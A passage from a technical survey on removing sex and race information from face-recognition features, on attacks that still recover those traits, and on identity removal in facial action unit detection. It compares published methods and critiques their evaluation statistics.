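The spread is the standard deviation of the four accuracies. Gong and colleagues claim that DebFace narrowed it, but the spread calculated from their printed accuracies is 0.63 for the earlier method. By these figures, DebFace was less accurate for every group, and its accuracy varied more between groups.

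### PASS: adversaries after training

DebFace requires training a recognition network from scratch, so an organisation that adopted it would have to reprocess every enrolled person's photograph, which it might no longer have. *PASS* (Protected Attribute Suppression System; Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a small network to convert the features of a finished recogniser, so existing templates can be converted directly. The network is trained in four stages and has one linear layer with a simple non-linearity, which turns 512 numbers into 256.

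1. The small network trains with an identity classifier to recognise people.
2. It stays fixed while several adversaries learn to predict the trait from its output.
3. The adversaries stay fixed while the small network and the identity classifier lower the identity loss plus λ × the penalty. The penalty is the uniform-guess loss from DebFace, but only the adversary that gives the largest loss counts.
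4. The small network stays fixed while one adversary trains again.

Stages 3 and 4 alternate, with a different adversary updated each time. After every 40 rounds, all the adversaries start again from random weights.

Updating one adversary at a time is meant to stop the network from moving information about sex back and forth between sets of feature directions. If all the adversaries train together, the network can move this information to new directions. The adversaries then adapt to those and stop detecting sex in the old ones, so the network can move the information back. If only one adversary adapts, the others still penalise the old directions. In the experiment with ArcFace, a new classifier predicted sex with 82.1% accuracy from the original features, 81.8% when all the adversaries were updated together and 73.7% when they were updated one at a time.

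Dhar and colleagues tested PASS on IJB-C, training the new classifier on 60,000 images and testing it on 20,000 images of other people. The table below also includes MultiPASS, a version that removes sex and race together. Accuracies and TARs are in percent. The gap is the difference in TAR between pairs of men and pairs of women, in percentage points.

| | ArcFace | PASS (sex) | MultiPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
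| Accuracy of predicting sex | 82.1 | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| TAR at FAR 1 in 100,000 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Gap | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| TAR at FAR 1 in 10,000 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 93.4 |
| Gap | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| TAR at FAR 1 in 1,000 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
| Gap | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

PASS lowered TAR by about one point and had no consistent effect on the gap, which widened at a FAR of 1 in 10,000. MultiPASS nearly closed the gap at the strictest setting but widened it at the loosest.

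The gap between men and women narrowed more for Crystalface, an older recogniser that treated them less equally. At a FAR of 1 in 1,000, it fell from 2.8 points to zero, but this was because recognition got worse for both groups, and more so for men. Men's TAR fell from 95.2% to 90.9% and women's from 92.4% to 90.9%.

Dhar and colleagues had no large dataset labelled for skin tone, so they trained on race labels instead. A classifier could still use Crystalface's features to identify skin as light, medium or dark 83.8% of the time, down from 89.3% (chance was 33%). With ArcFace, the TAR gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned pairs at a FAR of 1 in 10,000 fell from 1.3 points to about 0.6, and the overall TAR fell from 95.3% to 93.4%.

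These tests probably understate how much of the trait remains. The classifier correctly predicted sex from the original ArcFace features only 82% of the time. In the 2026 study by Öztürk's team, the strongest attacker, trained on millions of images, reached 96% on the same benchmark with a smaller ArcFace network. When the team retrained PASS with six different penalty weights, their attackers always predicted sex with more than 70% accuracy and race with more than 50%.

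### Recovering a hidden trait by finding lookalikes

Researchers usually test removal by training a classifier on the protected features. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler, three-step attack. It works because people whom a face recogniser scores as similar are usually the same sex, and a protected system must keep most of these similarities to still recognise people well.

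1. Collect photographs labelled by sex, one per person, with equal numbers of men and women, and run them through the protection software.
2. Compare the stolen template with each of them, using the system's own comparison method.
3. Average the ten highest scores among the men and the ten highest among the women, and predict the sex with the higher average.

The attacker needs a working copy of the software but doesn't have to know how it works. Osorio-Roig and colleagues attacked two systems, PFRNet and PE-MIU. PFRNet, the autoencoder that matches moments across groups, changes the features. PE-MIU cuts each template into blocks and shuffles them, then realigns the blocks when it compares two templates. In the table, the attacker's photographs and the stolen templates always come from different datasets. Each figure is the percentage of people whose sex the best method predicted correctly.

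| System | Attacker's photographs | Stolen templates | Classifier, no protection | Classifier, protected | Lookalike attack, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | LFW | Adience | 91.0 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| PFRNet | Adience | CelebA | 94.5 | 63.2 | 82.2 |
| PFRNet | Adience | LFW | 96.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| PFRNet | CelebA | Adience | 91.4 | 86.0 | 72.9 |
| PE-MIU | LFW | Adience | 91.3 | 64.1 | 90.8 |
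| PE-MIU | LFW | ColorFeret | 96.2 | 70.9 | 87.4 |
| PE-MIU | Adience | LFW | 96.7 | 63.1 | 89.0 |
| PE-MIU | Adience | ColorFeret | 89.0 | 62.1 | 83.3 |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | LFW | 98.2 | 57.6 | 94.4 |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | Adience | 89.5 | 59.2 | 89.7 |

PE-MIU defeats ordinary classifiers by shuffling the numbers they receive, but its own comparison method undoes the shuffling for the attacker. Against PFRNet, the attack gained much less, and in one case it did worse than an ordinary classifier. In that case the attacker's photographs came from CelebA, the dataset PFRNet was trained on, and Osorio-Roig and colleagues suggest that PFRNet hides sex better for people in its training data. The best figures were picked from tests of several score weightings and list lengths, so an attacker who had to choose these in advance would do slightly worse.

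Öztürk and colleagues could also work out the order of PE-MIU's blocks from a model of the unprotected features when the blocks had at least 32 numbers. Their attackers then came within 11 points of the accuracy they reached without protection.

Attacks also work on systems that alter the photograph instead of the features. In *PrivacyProber*, Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022) tried to restore the hidden traits in altered images from three face datasets. They recovered considerable information with every technique tested, though some techniques resisted better than others. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) rebuilds faces from the templates of privacy-preserving recognition systems, and the rebuilt faces still show skin colour, age and sex.

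*Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) reports that face templates still leak substantial information about demographic traits after template protection, compression or added noise alone. Classifiers' accuracy fell to chance only after the researchers also used homomorphic encryption, which allows templates to be compared without decryption. Encryption hides the template only from people without the key, so the organisation that holds the key can still infer the traits.

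### What near-chance removal costs

In 2026, Öztürk and colleagues compared ten earlier methods with their own, TEMPER, on features from the same ArcFace network. Like PASS, TEMPER is a linear map trained against an adversary, but it differs in three ways. The map starts from the main directions of variation in the features, so its output can already be used for face recognition before adversarial training begins. A second penalty keeps the similarity between two pictures of the same person close to its original value. The adversary also trains on templates from earlier steps, which discourages the map from returning to a previous way of hiding demographic traits.

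Every method was trained on one dataset and tested on others. The table shows the highest true accept rate (TAR) at a false accept rate (FAR) of 1 in 1,000 for each limit on how well the best of four kinds of attacker could predict sex. Without any removal, the TAR is 97.6%.

| Method | Sex predicted at most 52.5% | At most 55% | At most 60% | At most 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | none | none | none | none |
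| Keeping a random subset of features | 4.0 | 31.6 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| PE-MIU | 64.7 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 94.6 |
| FaRM, designed for text | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 84.6 |
| TEMPER | 82.4 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |

"None" means that no setting met the limit. TEMPER is the best method in every column, but when it holds attackers to 52.5% accuracy, near chance, it misses 17.6% of same-person pairs, compared with 2.4% for the original features. Raising the limit to 55% removes more than half of that increase. For race, the best TAR near chance is 79.6%.

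Some methods reduced trait prediction to chance by destroying the features. One setting of PFRNet gave nearly identical templates to everyone, so sex could not be predicted, but the true accept rate (TAR) was below 0.1%.

The near-chance results also depend on the attacker's data. When Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on half of the test people and tested them on the other half, the attackers' score for race on one TEMPER model rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. They scored 28.7% and 30.0% on the two models that hid race best, above the 27.5% that the team counts as near chance. One model still kept the score for sex within the team's near-chance limit.

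### Equal features, unequal errors

DebFace and PASS both assume that removing information about a trait from the features makes face recognition more equal across groups. Dhar and colleagues offer a theoretical reason: if the features contain nothing about sex, then nothing computed from them can depend on sex. This is true of a prediction made from one picture, but it doesn't guarantee equal error rates in face recognition, which compares two pictures and whose errors depend on whether they show the same person.

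For example, suppose an encoder gives each picture one of 1,000 codes, and all the codes are equally common in groups A and B. Pictures of two different people then match by chance 1 time in 1,000 in both groups. But two pictures of the same person could match 95% of the time in group A and only 85% in group B, perhaps because poor lighting makes group B's pictures less consistent. The system would wrongly reject 5% of genuine matches in group A and 15% in group B, even though no classifier could identify the group from a single picture's code.

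Score distributions also differ between groups, and a recognition system normally applies the same threshold to everyone. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this can produce different error rates. The gaps that Dhar and colleagues report do not measure this effect, because they set FAR separately for each group, which in effect gives men and women different thresholds. The AUROC that Gong and colleagues use does not measure it either, because it involves no threshold.

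A small difference between groups in the spread of scores can cause a large difference in false accept rates, because the threshold lies far out in the tail. Suppose the scores of different-person pairs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 0.10 in one group and 0.11 in the other. At a threshold of 0.40, the first group has 0.3 false accepts per 10,000 pairs and the second has 1.4, more than four times as many.

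Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, also argue that balancing the training data can bring the groups' average scores together without fixing the tails of the score distributions. Their training loss therefore uses demographic labels to choose which pairs of faces to compare. They report fairer results than balancing alone, with competitive recognition accuracy.

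Experiments also show that predictability and error gaps can change separately. As a comparison for PASS, Dhar and colleagues covered the hair in every picture. Sex was still 80.8% predictable, barely less than before. At a FAR of 1 in 1,000, the error gap between men and women fell from 1.3 points to 0.5, smaller than with PASS, but at 1 in 10,000, covering the hair widened the gap to 10 points.

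Öztürk and colleagues found that removing traits brought the false accept rates of demographic groups closer together, but raised the rate at which true matches were rejected. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the use, since a false reject can lock someone out of their phone and a false accept can wrongly match someone to a suspect.

### When simpler methods beat an adversary

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami et al., 2019) compared adversarial training with simpler ways of preventing a model from relying on a trait. The first experiment used small pictures of ten kinds of object. In the training set, five kinds were 95% colour and 5% greyscale, and the other five were the reverse. The test set had every picture in both forms, so a model that used colour as a clue would do badly. A plain network classified 89.0% of the colour test pictures correctly, while one trained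 only on greyscale pictures classified 93.0% of them correctly.

The second test was to detect 34 attributes, such as smiling, in CelebA photographs. Many of these attributes are much more common among one sex in the data. The score is the mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with an attribute above those without it, weighted so that men and women count equally.

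| Training method | Objects, accuracy (%) | CelebA, mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.5 | 74.7 |
| Adversary | 83.8 | 71.9 |
| Oversampling rare combinations | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| Predicting class and group together | 90.3 | 73.8 |
| Separate head for each group | 92.0 | 76.3 |

Oversampling shows the model rare combinations more often, such as a colour picture of an object that mostly appears in greyscale. The fourth method corrects the model's predictions for how often each combination appears in training, but Wang and colleagues did not apply the correction to CelebA. In the last method, each group has its own head on a shared encoder, and the model adds the heads' scores at test time. Within the colour pictures, for example, colour can't help to identify the object, so that group's head gains little from using it.

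The adversary did worst on both tests, probably because it was trained to make the features fully independent of the group in data where the group and the label were strongly related. Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that a classifier using features with no information about colour would have an average error of at least 45% on the training pictures, since the mostly-colour objects make up 95% of one group and 5% of the other. The adversary did not remove all the colour information, but the encoder had already begun to confuse the objects. A new classifier could still tell colour from greyscale 78.2% of the time, compared with 99.0% before.

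Wang and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a good encoder learns information about the group as part of learning good features. A linear classifier could tell colour from greyscale pictures with 82% accuracy using features from a network trained only on colour pictures. Removing that information may therefore damage features the task needs. The same could happen with sex if the features that reveal it also help to detect an attribute.

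The result is not universal, since an adversary raised accuracy by ten points in the FairFace comparison by Kavak's team. Wang and colleagues tested adversaries that did not use the label, so their results are weak evidence about adversaries that compare only examples with the same label.

The simpler methods have limits too. Separate heads improved results on 24 of the 34 CelebA attributes, including every attribute where at least 80% of the positive examples came from one sex, but they helped less when the imbalance was mild. Oversampling did best on CelebA. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the greyscale pictures with pictures of similar objects from another dataset, oversampling scored 78.6%, below the plain network's 79.4%, because the model memorised the few repeated pictures. Separate heads scored 83.5% on the same test, and the adversary scored 74.1%.

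All of these methods need group labels during training. Oversampling and separate heads are options for making accuracy more equal across groups, but not for hiding sex from anyone who obtains the features, because they don't penalise the encoder for representing it.

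## Accuracy on people the model has not seen

An identity adversary can improve AU detection on people the model has not seen even when those people remain easy to recognise, so its effect on accuracy has to be measured separately from its effect on identity. Two studies measured accuracy on subject-exclusive splits. Zhang and colleagues added an adversary to E-Net, a convolutional network designed by another team, and credit the scores without the adversary to that team. Ning and colleagues trained their vision transformer both with and without an adversary. The figures are F1 scores averaged over all AUs and folds.

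| Study | Dataset | No adversary | Adversary | Gain | AUs that rose | AUs that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | BP4D | 52.1 | 55.4 | 3.3 | 8 of 12 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DISFA | 44.4 | 49.2 | 4.8 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Ning and colleagues | BP4D | 66.6 | 67.1 | 0.5 | 8 of 12 | 3 |
| Ning and colleagues | BP4D+ | 66.2 | 66.8 | 0.6 | 7 of 12 | 4 |
| Ning and colleagues | DISFA | 68.7 | 70.1 | 1.4 | 7 of 8 | 1 |

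The average rose on every dataset. The older gains are larger, but they are measured against a much weaker detector. The 2018 DISFA result also comes from an unusual test, in which Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder on BP4D alone and then fitted only a linear layer on DISFA. That gain is therefore for features learned from one set of people and used on another.

### Which movements improved

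The table below lists BP4D's action units from most to least common. The third column is the F1 of a detector that flags every frame, calculated from the base rates that Hinduja and colleagues give.

| AU | Base rate (%) | Flag every frame | Zhang: no adversary | Zhang: adversary | Ning: no adversary | Ning: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 74.5 | 80.8 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| 12 | 56 | 72.0 | 85.1 | 83.7 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
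| 7 | 55 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| 14 | 47 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| 6 | 46 | 63.1 | 75.6 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 79.8 |
| 17 | 34 | 51.1 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| 1 | 21 | 34.8 | 37.6 | 39.2 | 59.2 | 62.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 33.7 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| 2 | 17 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 35.2 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| 15 | 17 | 28.9 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
| 23 | 17 | 28.3 | 21.9 | 37.3 | 55.3 | 53.1 |
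| 24 | 15 | 26.2 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 56.9 | 54.7 |

In the 2018 study, AU14, AU23 and AU24 account for 37 of the 40 F1 points gained across the twelve AUs. Scores fell on four of the five most common AUs. On AU14 and AU23, E-Net without the adversary scored below a detector that flags every frame, and on AU24 it scored only 3 points above one. It had barely learned these movements, so a change that only made it flag them more often could have raised its F1. On AU14, flagging every frame would have gained 6.8 points, most of the 8.7 that the adversary added. On AU23 and AU24, the adversarial model scored 9 and 16 points above the detector that flags every frame, so it did learn to detect them to some extent.

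E-Net improved accuracy as much without an adversary, by adding layers that examine cropped patches of the face. It reached 55.9 on BP4D and 48.5 on DISFA. Zhang and colleagues point out that their adversary matches this without the 78 million extra parameters.

On DISFA, most of the gain comes from AU2, the outer brow raiser, which rose from 6.1 to 39.7. The other seven AUs gained an average of 0.6 points, and one of them, AU12, fell from 71.1 to 55.0.

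The newer study doesn't reproduce the pattern. AU23 and AU24, which gained the most in the 2018 study, each lost 2.2 points on BP4D. On BP4D+, AU4 gained 8.0 points and the other eleven AUs together lost 0.6. The gains on DISFA are more even. Over the three datasets, 22 of 32 AU scores rose and 8 fell. A split this uneven would rarely occur by chance if the scores were independent, but AUs scored on the same people by the same networks are not independent.

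Ning and colleagues' gains are also smaller on the folds they did not use to compare values of λ. On the comparison folds, the best λ added 0.8 points on BP4D, 1.2 on BP4D+ and 2.4 on DISFA. If the published averages are means over folds, the gains on the remaining folds were only about 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 points. One such difference could be luck, but choosing a setting by its score on the test people tends to produce this pattern.

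### How much the split matters

Hinduja and colleagues also used their four random divisions of BP4D+ to measure how much a score depends on which people are in which fold. They kept the network fixed and trained and tested on every fold, which gave 12 F1 scores for each AU. They called 1.96 standard deviations of these scores the 95% margin. For ResNet50, a standard image network, the margin ranges from ±2.0 points on AU10 to ±15.6 on AU24, with an average of ±6.5. They conclude that a difference in average F1 below about 6 points may be due only to the split. All five gains above are below that threshold.

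Comparing against ±6.5 is too strict, because that margin applies to one AU on one fold, while a published score averages 12 AUs over three folds. If those 36 numbers were independent and each had a margin of ±6.5, the margin on their mean would be 6.5/√36, or ±1.1. Using the twelve AUs' separate margins gives ±1.3, because the noisiest AUs add more to the error than the simpler calculation assumes.

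The scores are not fully independent, however. A person whose face is hard to read lowers the scores of several AUs at once. If all twelve AUs rose and fell together, averaging over them wouldn't help, and only averaging over the three folds would reduce the noise, to 6.5/√3, or ±3.8. Any two training sets in a three-fold design also share half their people, which could widen the margin further. But the three test folds together always contain the same 140 people, so an easy fold makes the others harder, and part of the variation cancels. Comparing the overall means of the four partitions would measure the variation directly, though four is very few.

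The same confusion affects their finding that five folds are noisier than three. The margin for one AU on one fold rose from ±6.5 with three folds to ±9.9 with five, which they attribute to smaller test folds. But the reported score averages the results from all the folds. Dividing the margins by √3 and √5 gives ±3.8 and ±4.4, a much smaller difference.

Eight of the 17 published BP4D+ scores they list equal the scores that Ning and colleagues list for BP4D, an easy mistake because the names differ by one character. For example, they list CLEF at 65.9 on BP4D+, but Ning and colleagues list 65.9 as its BP4D score and 63.1 as its BP4D+ score. The list therefore can't show how tightly methods cluster on BP4D+.

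### Comparing two models on the same folds

A study of identity removal needs the margin of error on the difference between two models, and testing both on the same folds makes that margin smaller. For example, a fold with many people who never lower their brows makes AU4 harder for both models, so their scores tend to fall together. If the two models' scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation r across folds, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.9, the multiplier on σ is 0.45, and the margins of ±1.3 to ±3.8 shrink to between ±0.6 and ±1.7. With r = 0, the multiplier is 1.41, and they grow to between ±1.9 and ±5.3.

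Some cancellation is likely, because Hinduja and colleagues tested three quite different networks and found the same AUs unstable in all of them. They also found that the ranking of models can change with the folds, so the correlation is not perfect. A gain of 0.5 or 0.6 would be at or below the margin even with r = 0.9. A gain of 3.3 would be well above it, but the baseline score came from another team, so differences in training could account for part of the gain. All of these margins come from BP4D+. The largest of Ning and colleagues' gains is on DISFA, which has only 27 people and so probably has a wider margin.

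A sound test of identity removal would need the following.

1. Train both models on identical folds, repeat this with several random partitions, and use several random seeds for each.
2. Set aside validation people, separate from the test fold, and use them to choose λ, the learning rate and the stopping epoch for each model.
3. Treat the person as the unit. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count the hits, false alarms and misses, so it is enough to store three counts per person, AU and model. Draw 140 people with replacement, add up their counts, calculate the difference in F1 between the two models, and repeat a thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.
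4. Report AUROC next to F1. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can reveal whether the model ranks frames better or has only become quicker to flag them.
5. Include an adversary trained on made-up identities, to separate the removal of identity from slower overfitting.

Resampling people treats the trained networks as fixed, so the repeated training in the first step is also necessary. AUROC had a smaller margin than F1 in the BP4D+ experiment (±3.4 points versus ±6.5), but this alone does not solve the noise problem, because two models may also differ less in AUROC than in F1.

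### Testing on a different dataset

Even a perfect split of one dataset tests a model only on people filmed by the same laboratory in the same way. Hinduja and colleagues therefore recommend leave-one-dataset-out testing. They train on four datasets, test on the fifth, and repeat until each has been the test set. The five datasets are BP4D, BP4D+, DISFA, GFT (spontaneous expressions from a group task) and UNBC (videos of people with shoulder pain). Their detector is a ResNet50 with a separate attention module for each AU, and it uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout. These are the averages of their per-AU scores.

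| Dataset held out | AUs scored | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BP4D | 12 | 61.3 |
| BP4D+ | 12 | 56.9 |
| DISFA | 7 | 46.3 |
| GFT | 12 | 32.5 |
| UNBC | 6 | 21.0 |

A ResNet50 without the extra modules averaged 60.2 on BP4D+ in the three-fold experiment, so holding out all of BP4D+ lowered the score by only about 3 points. This is a mild test because BP4D remained in the training data, and GFT and UNBC are much harder.

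Much of the drop in F1 comes from the decision threshold. AU10 is present in 59% of BP4D's frames and 1% of UNBC's, and a threshold suited to the first rate produces far too many false positives at the second. On AU6 in UNBC, the detector still ranked frames fairly well (AUROC 0.837), although its yes-or-no decisions were poor (F1 41.9). Averaged over the twelve AUs, F1 was 19 points lower on the held-out dataset than on the training datasets, while AUROC was 0.03 lower.

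Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't involve random fold assignment, but the people in each dataset are still a sample, and there are only five datasets. The datasets also differ in camera, lighting and coders, so a lower score can't be attributed to new identities alone. The experiments test one model without identity removal, so they can't show whether an adversary helps under this protocol.

*DeepFN* (Hernandez, McDuff and colleagues, 2021) tested identity removal across datasets by altering the images instead of penalising the features. It redrew every face as the same template person, the most expressive subject in BP4D. For each new person, the method trains an autoencoder with one shared encoder and two decoders, one that rebuilds that person and one that rebuilds the template. Passing a frame through the encoder and then the template's decoder produces the template's face with the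 new person's expression. This needs video of each person but no AU labels.

They then trained a very small AU detector with 388,000 parameters. Each run used four people for training, two for validation and the rest for testing, with 20 random draws per condition. The score is the average of F1 and accuracy.

| Training and test data | Original faces | Redrawn faces |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 60.3 | 61.4 |
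| Different people | 55.0 | 59.6 |
| Same sex | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| Other sex | 52.6 | 57.7 |
| Similar skin tone | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| Light to dark skin, or the reverse | 49.9 | 57.4 |
| Same dataset | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| Other dataset | 44.6 | 51.1 |

Redrawing the faces raised the score by 6.5 points on another dataset and by 7.5 points within a dataset, so the gap between the two scores widened from 9.4 to 10.4 points. Hernandez and colleagues count the gap as partly closed, which is true only if the score for redrawn faces on a new dataset is compared with the score for original faces on the old one. For skin tone, the gap did shrink, from 5.3 points to 1.3. The gain on another dataset also depended on which dataset the model was trained on. It was only 2.1 points when the model was trained on BP4D and tested on DISFA, perhaps because the BP4D template suited DISFA's pictures badly.

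These results probably overstate how much redrawing would improve a modern detector. A tiny network trained on four people can benefit a lot from easier pictures, and the researchers expect smaller benefits with more people and larger networks. Their significance tests compare repeated draws from the same 40 people, so the p-values are too low.

### Redrawing the face for larger networks

Two other systems of this kind used larger networks, but their developers tested the effect of redrawing only within single datasets. In *Norface*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) trained a single network to redraw any face with a fixed identity, pose and background. One loss keeps the new face recognisable as the target person. Others keep the expression close to the original, including one for the eyebrows, where small movements are easily lost. The classifier receives the original and redrawn pictures together.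 On subject-exclusive folds, redrawing raised F1 from 67.2 to 69.3 on BP4D, from 64.8 to 66.7 on BP4D+, and from 70.2 to 72.7 on DISFA.

These gains are larger than those Ning and colleagues obtained from their adversary, and one control suggests that the redrawn pictures matter. When Liu and colleagues gave the classifier the expression features that guide the redrawing instead of the redrawn pictures, F1 on BP4D was 67.1, no better than the baseline. But they chose the target person from ten candidates by AU detection performance, and another candidate scored 1.1 points lower. They also report that a model trained only on BP4D scored 62.6 on BP4D+, 5 points above the best earlier method in their comparison. They don't report this result for their own classifier without redrawing, so it's unclear how much of the lead comes from removing identity.

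In *Identity-Free Facial Expression Recognition using conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, Cai, Meng and colleagues (2019) averaged the neutral faces in a dataset to make a face that belongs to no real person. They then trained their system, IF-GAN, to give this face the expression in any input picture. The task was to name one of six basic emotions, and no person appeared in more than one of the ten folds.

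| Dataset | Test images | ResNet-34 | IF-GAN | Gain in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BU-3DFE | 1,200 | 82.83% | 84.25% | 17 |
| CK+ | 927 | 93.85% | 95.90% | 19 |
| MMI | 624 | 71.31% | 74.52% | 20 |

The CK+ and MMI test sets contain three neighbouring frames from each video, and a classifier will usually give all three the same label, so the gains there amount to six or seven videos. Cai and colleagues claim that the generated faces contain no identity information, but they support this with example pictures, not a recognition test. Their classifier, like Norface's, also takes the original picture as input, so either could still use the person's identity.

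### Matching people with similar expressions

Other methods try to handle differences between people during training, without altering the pictures. *Causal Intervention for Subject-Deconfounded Facial Action Unit Recognition* (2022) treats the subject as a confounder, a variable that influences both the picture and the labels. To correct for it, the paper adds a module that can be built into almost any single-frame action unit (AU) detector.

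Kim and Song (2022), in *Optimal Transport-based Identity Matching for Identity-invariant Facial Expression Recognition*, look for frames in which two people have similar expressions. Their method, ELIM, estimates valence (how positive an expression is) and arousal (how excited it is). It groups each batch by person, picks one of ten people as a reference, and compares the others with that person. It measures the mismatch between two frames as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features, then uses an optimal transport algorithm to pair all the frames with the lowest total mismatch.

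Suppose the reference and another person each have a smiling and a neutral frame, with equal weight. The mismatch is 0.1 between the two smiles, 0.2 between the two neutral faces, and 0.9 between a smile and a neutral face. The algorithm pairs smile with smile and neutral with neutral because the average mismatch is then 0.15, against 0.9 for the mixed pairing. Each frame's shift is its pair's mismatch multiplied by its weight, which gives 0.05 for the smile and 0.10 for the neutral face. ELIM subtracts the shift from the frame's features, rescales them, and trains the prediction head on the result.

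The shift is a single number, which ELIM subtracts from all 64 features of the frame. This changes their overall level but not the pattern among them, which could still identify the person. At test time, ELIM skips the matching, so any benefit must come from how the encoder learned.

On about 600 film clips, agreement with human ratings was 0.615 for valence and 0.614 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier method with the same encoder scored 0.59 and 0.54, but it was also designed to resist differences between people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handling identity. Kim and Song also found that accuracy kept rising as they trained on more people, as earlier studies of AU detectors had found.

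### More people in pretraining

Labelling more people's faces is expensive, but an encoder can also learn from unlabelled ones. Ning and colleagues pretrained theirs on nine million pictures of faces from eight public collections by hiding patches of each picture and training the network to fill them in. This gave a higher F1 on BP4D than the same pretraining on ImageNet, which contains pictures of everyday objects, for both network sizes they could compare. Larger networks also did better.

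The whole recipe seems to matter much more than the adversary. On BP4D+, an ordinary vision transformer from earlier work scored 61.6, the face-pretrained one scored 66.2, and the adversary added 0.6 to that. The 4.6-point difference also reflects changes in size and training, so pretraining may not account for all of it. Exposure to many faces could also explain why the adversary helped less in 2024 than in 2018, if the encoder already handles unfamiliar faces better. Testing this would require running the same adversary on encoders with and without face pretraining.

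### Adapting to each new person

*CLIP-AUTT* takes the opposite approach and adjusts the model to the person in the video. It builds on CLIP-AU, which uses an image-and-text model to compare a video with 46 short descriptions of facial movements, such as "nose wrinkled". A small classifier then predicts pain, stress or hesitancy from the 46 similarity scores.

At test time, the method slides a window over the video and keeps the stretch where the classifier is most confident, meaning where the entropy is lowest. It then changes the numbers that represent the 46 descriptions to lower the entropy further, without using labels. For example, if the classifier gives pain a probability of 70%, the entropy is 0.61, and moving to 90% lowers it to 0.33. The adjustment doesn't depend on whether the person is actually in pain, so it can also make a wrong prediction more confident.

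| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioVid (pain) | 78.0 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| StressID (stress) | 66.5 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 77.9 |
| BAH (hesitancy) | 68.3 | 69.8 | 40.3 | 41.1 |

Each row covers ten people not seen in training. Each StressID participant performed 11 tasks, so the test set has about 110 videos, and the large gain on StressID amounts to about 16 more videos classified correctly. When the researchers increased the number of test people from 10 to 30, accuracy stayed about three points above the unadapted model. On BioVid, choosing the window without any adaptation already gained 0.7 points.

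How much of this comes from knowing the person is also debatable. The method adapts to each video separately and then resets, so it carries nothing over between videos of the same person. It may be adjusting to the lighting or the camera as much as to the face. The clearest evidence that knowing a person helps is the DeepFN experiment on original faces, in which a detector trained on a person's own labelled frames scored 5.3 points higher than one trained on other people. Neither study compares adaptation with an identity adversary on the same test people.

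### The video that everyone watched

A subject-exclusive split puts different people in the training and test sets, but the same activities can appear in both. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, demonstrate the problem with EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In the datasets they studied, people watched film clips, and the designers gave each clip one emotion label. Everyone watched the same clips, so a model that identifies which clip a new person is watching can get the label without recognizing the person's emotion.

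One study tested three published encoders and found that a linear probe could identify the clip from their features at six to fifteen times the chance rate. It then held out both people and clips, and compared the results with a baseline that had the same training data and the same new people, but test clips that had appeared in training. On one dataset with two emotion classes, the DAEST encoder's accuracy fell from 81.8% on familiar clips to 61.0% on unfamiliar ones.

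As a control, Xu and Plataniotis repeated everything with shuffled training labels, which should give 50% accuracy. The scores were between 55% and 62%, because each method picks its best epoch on the test fold. This raised scores more on the smaller test folds with unfamiliar clips, which had hidden part of the loss in accuracy. After correcting for this, they put DAEST's loss at 26.1 points. Across all the encoders and datasets, the loss ranged from 2 to 44 points. These figures are lower bounds, since the encoders had seen every clip during pretraining.

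AU datasets also put everyone through the same tasks, but the labels don't come from the task. All 41 people in BP4D did the same eight tasks, and everyone in DISFA watched the same video. Human coders labelled the movements each person actually made, so recognising the task only helps a detector estimate how likely each movement is. For example, a frame from the cold-water task may look different from a frame of someone watching a film, and a detector could use the difference to guess how likely a smile is. An identity adversary wouldn't discourage this, because when everyone does every task, knowing the task doesn't help identify the person.

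The EEG test would transfer easily to BP4D. One could train a detector on two thirds of the people doing six of the tasks, then test it on the remaining people doing the other two. The matched baseline would test the same detector on the same people doing the six training tasks. Base rates differ between tasks, so AUROC would be a better score than F1.
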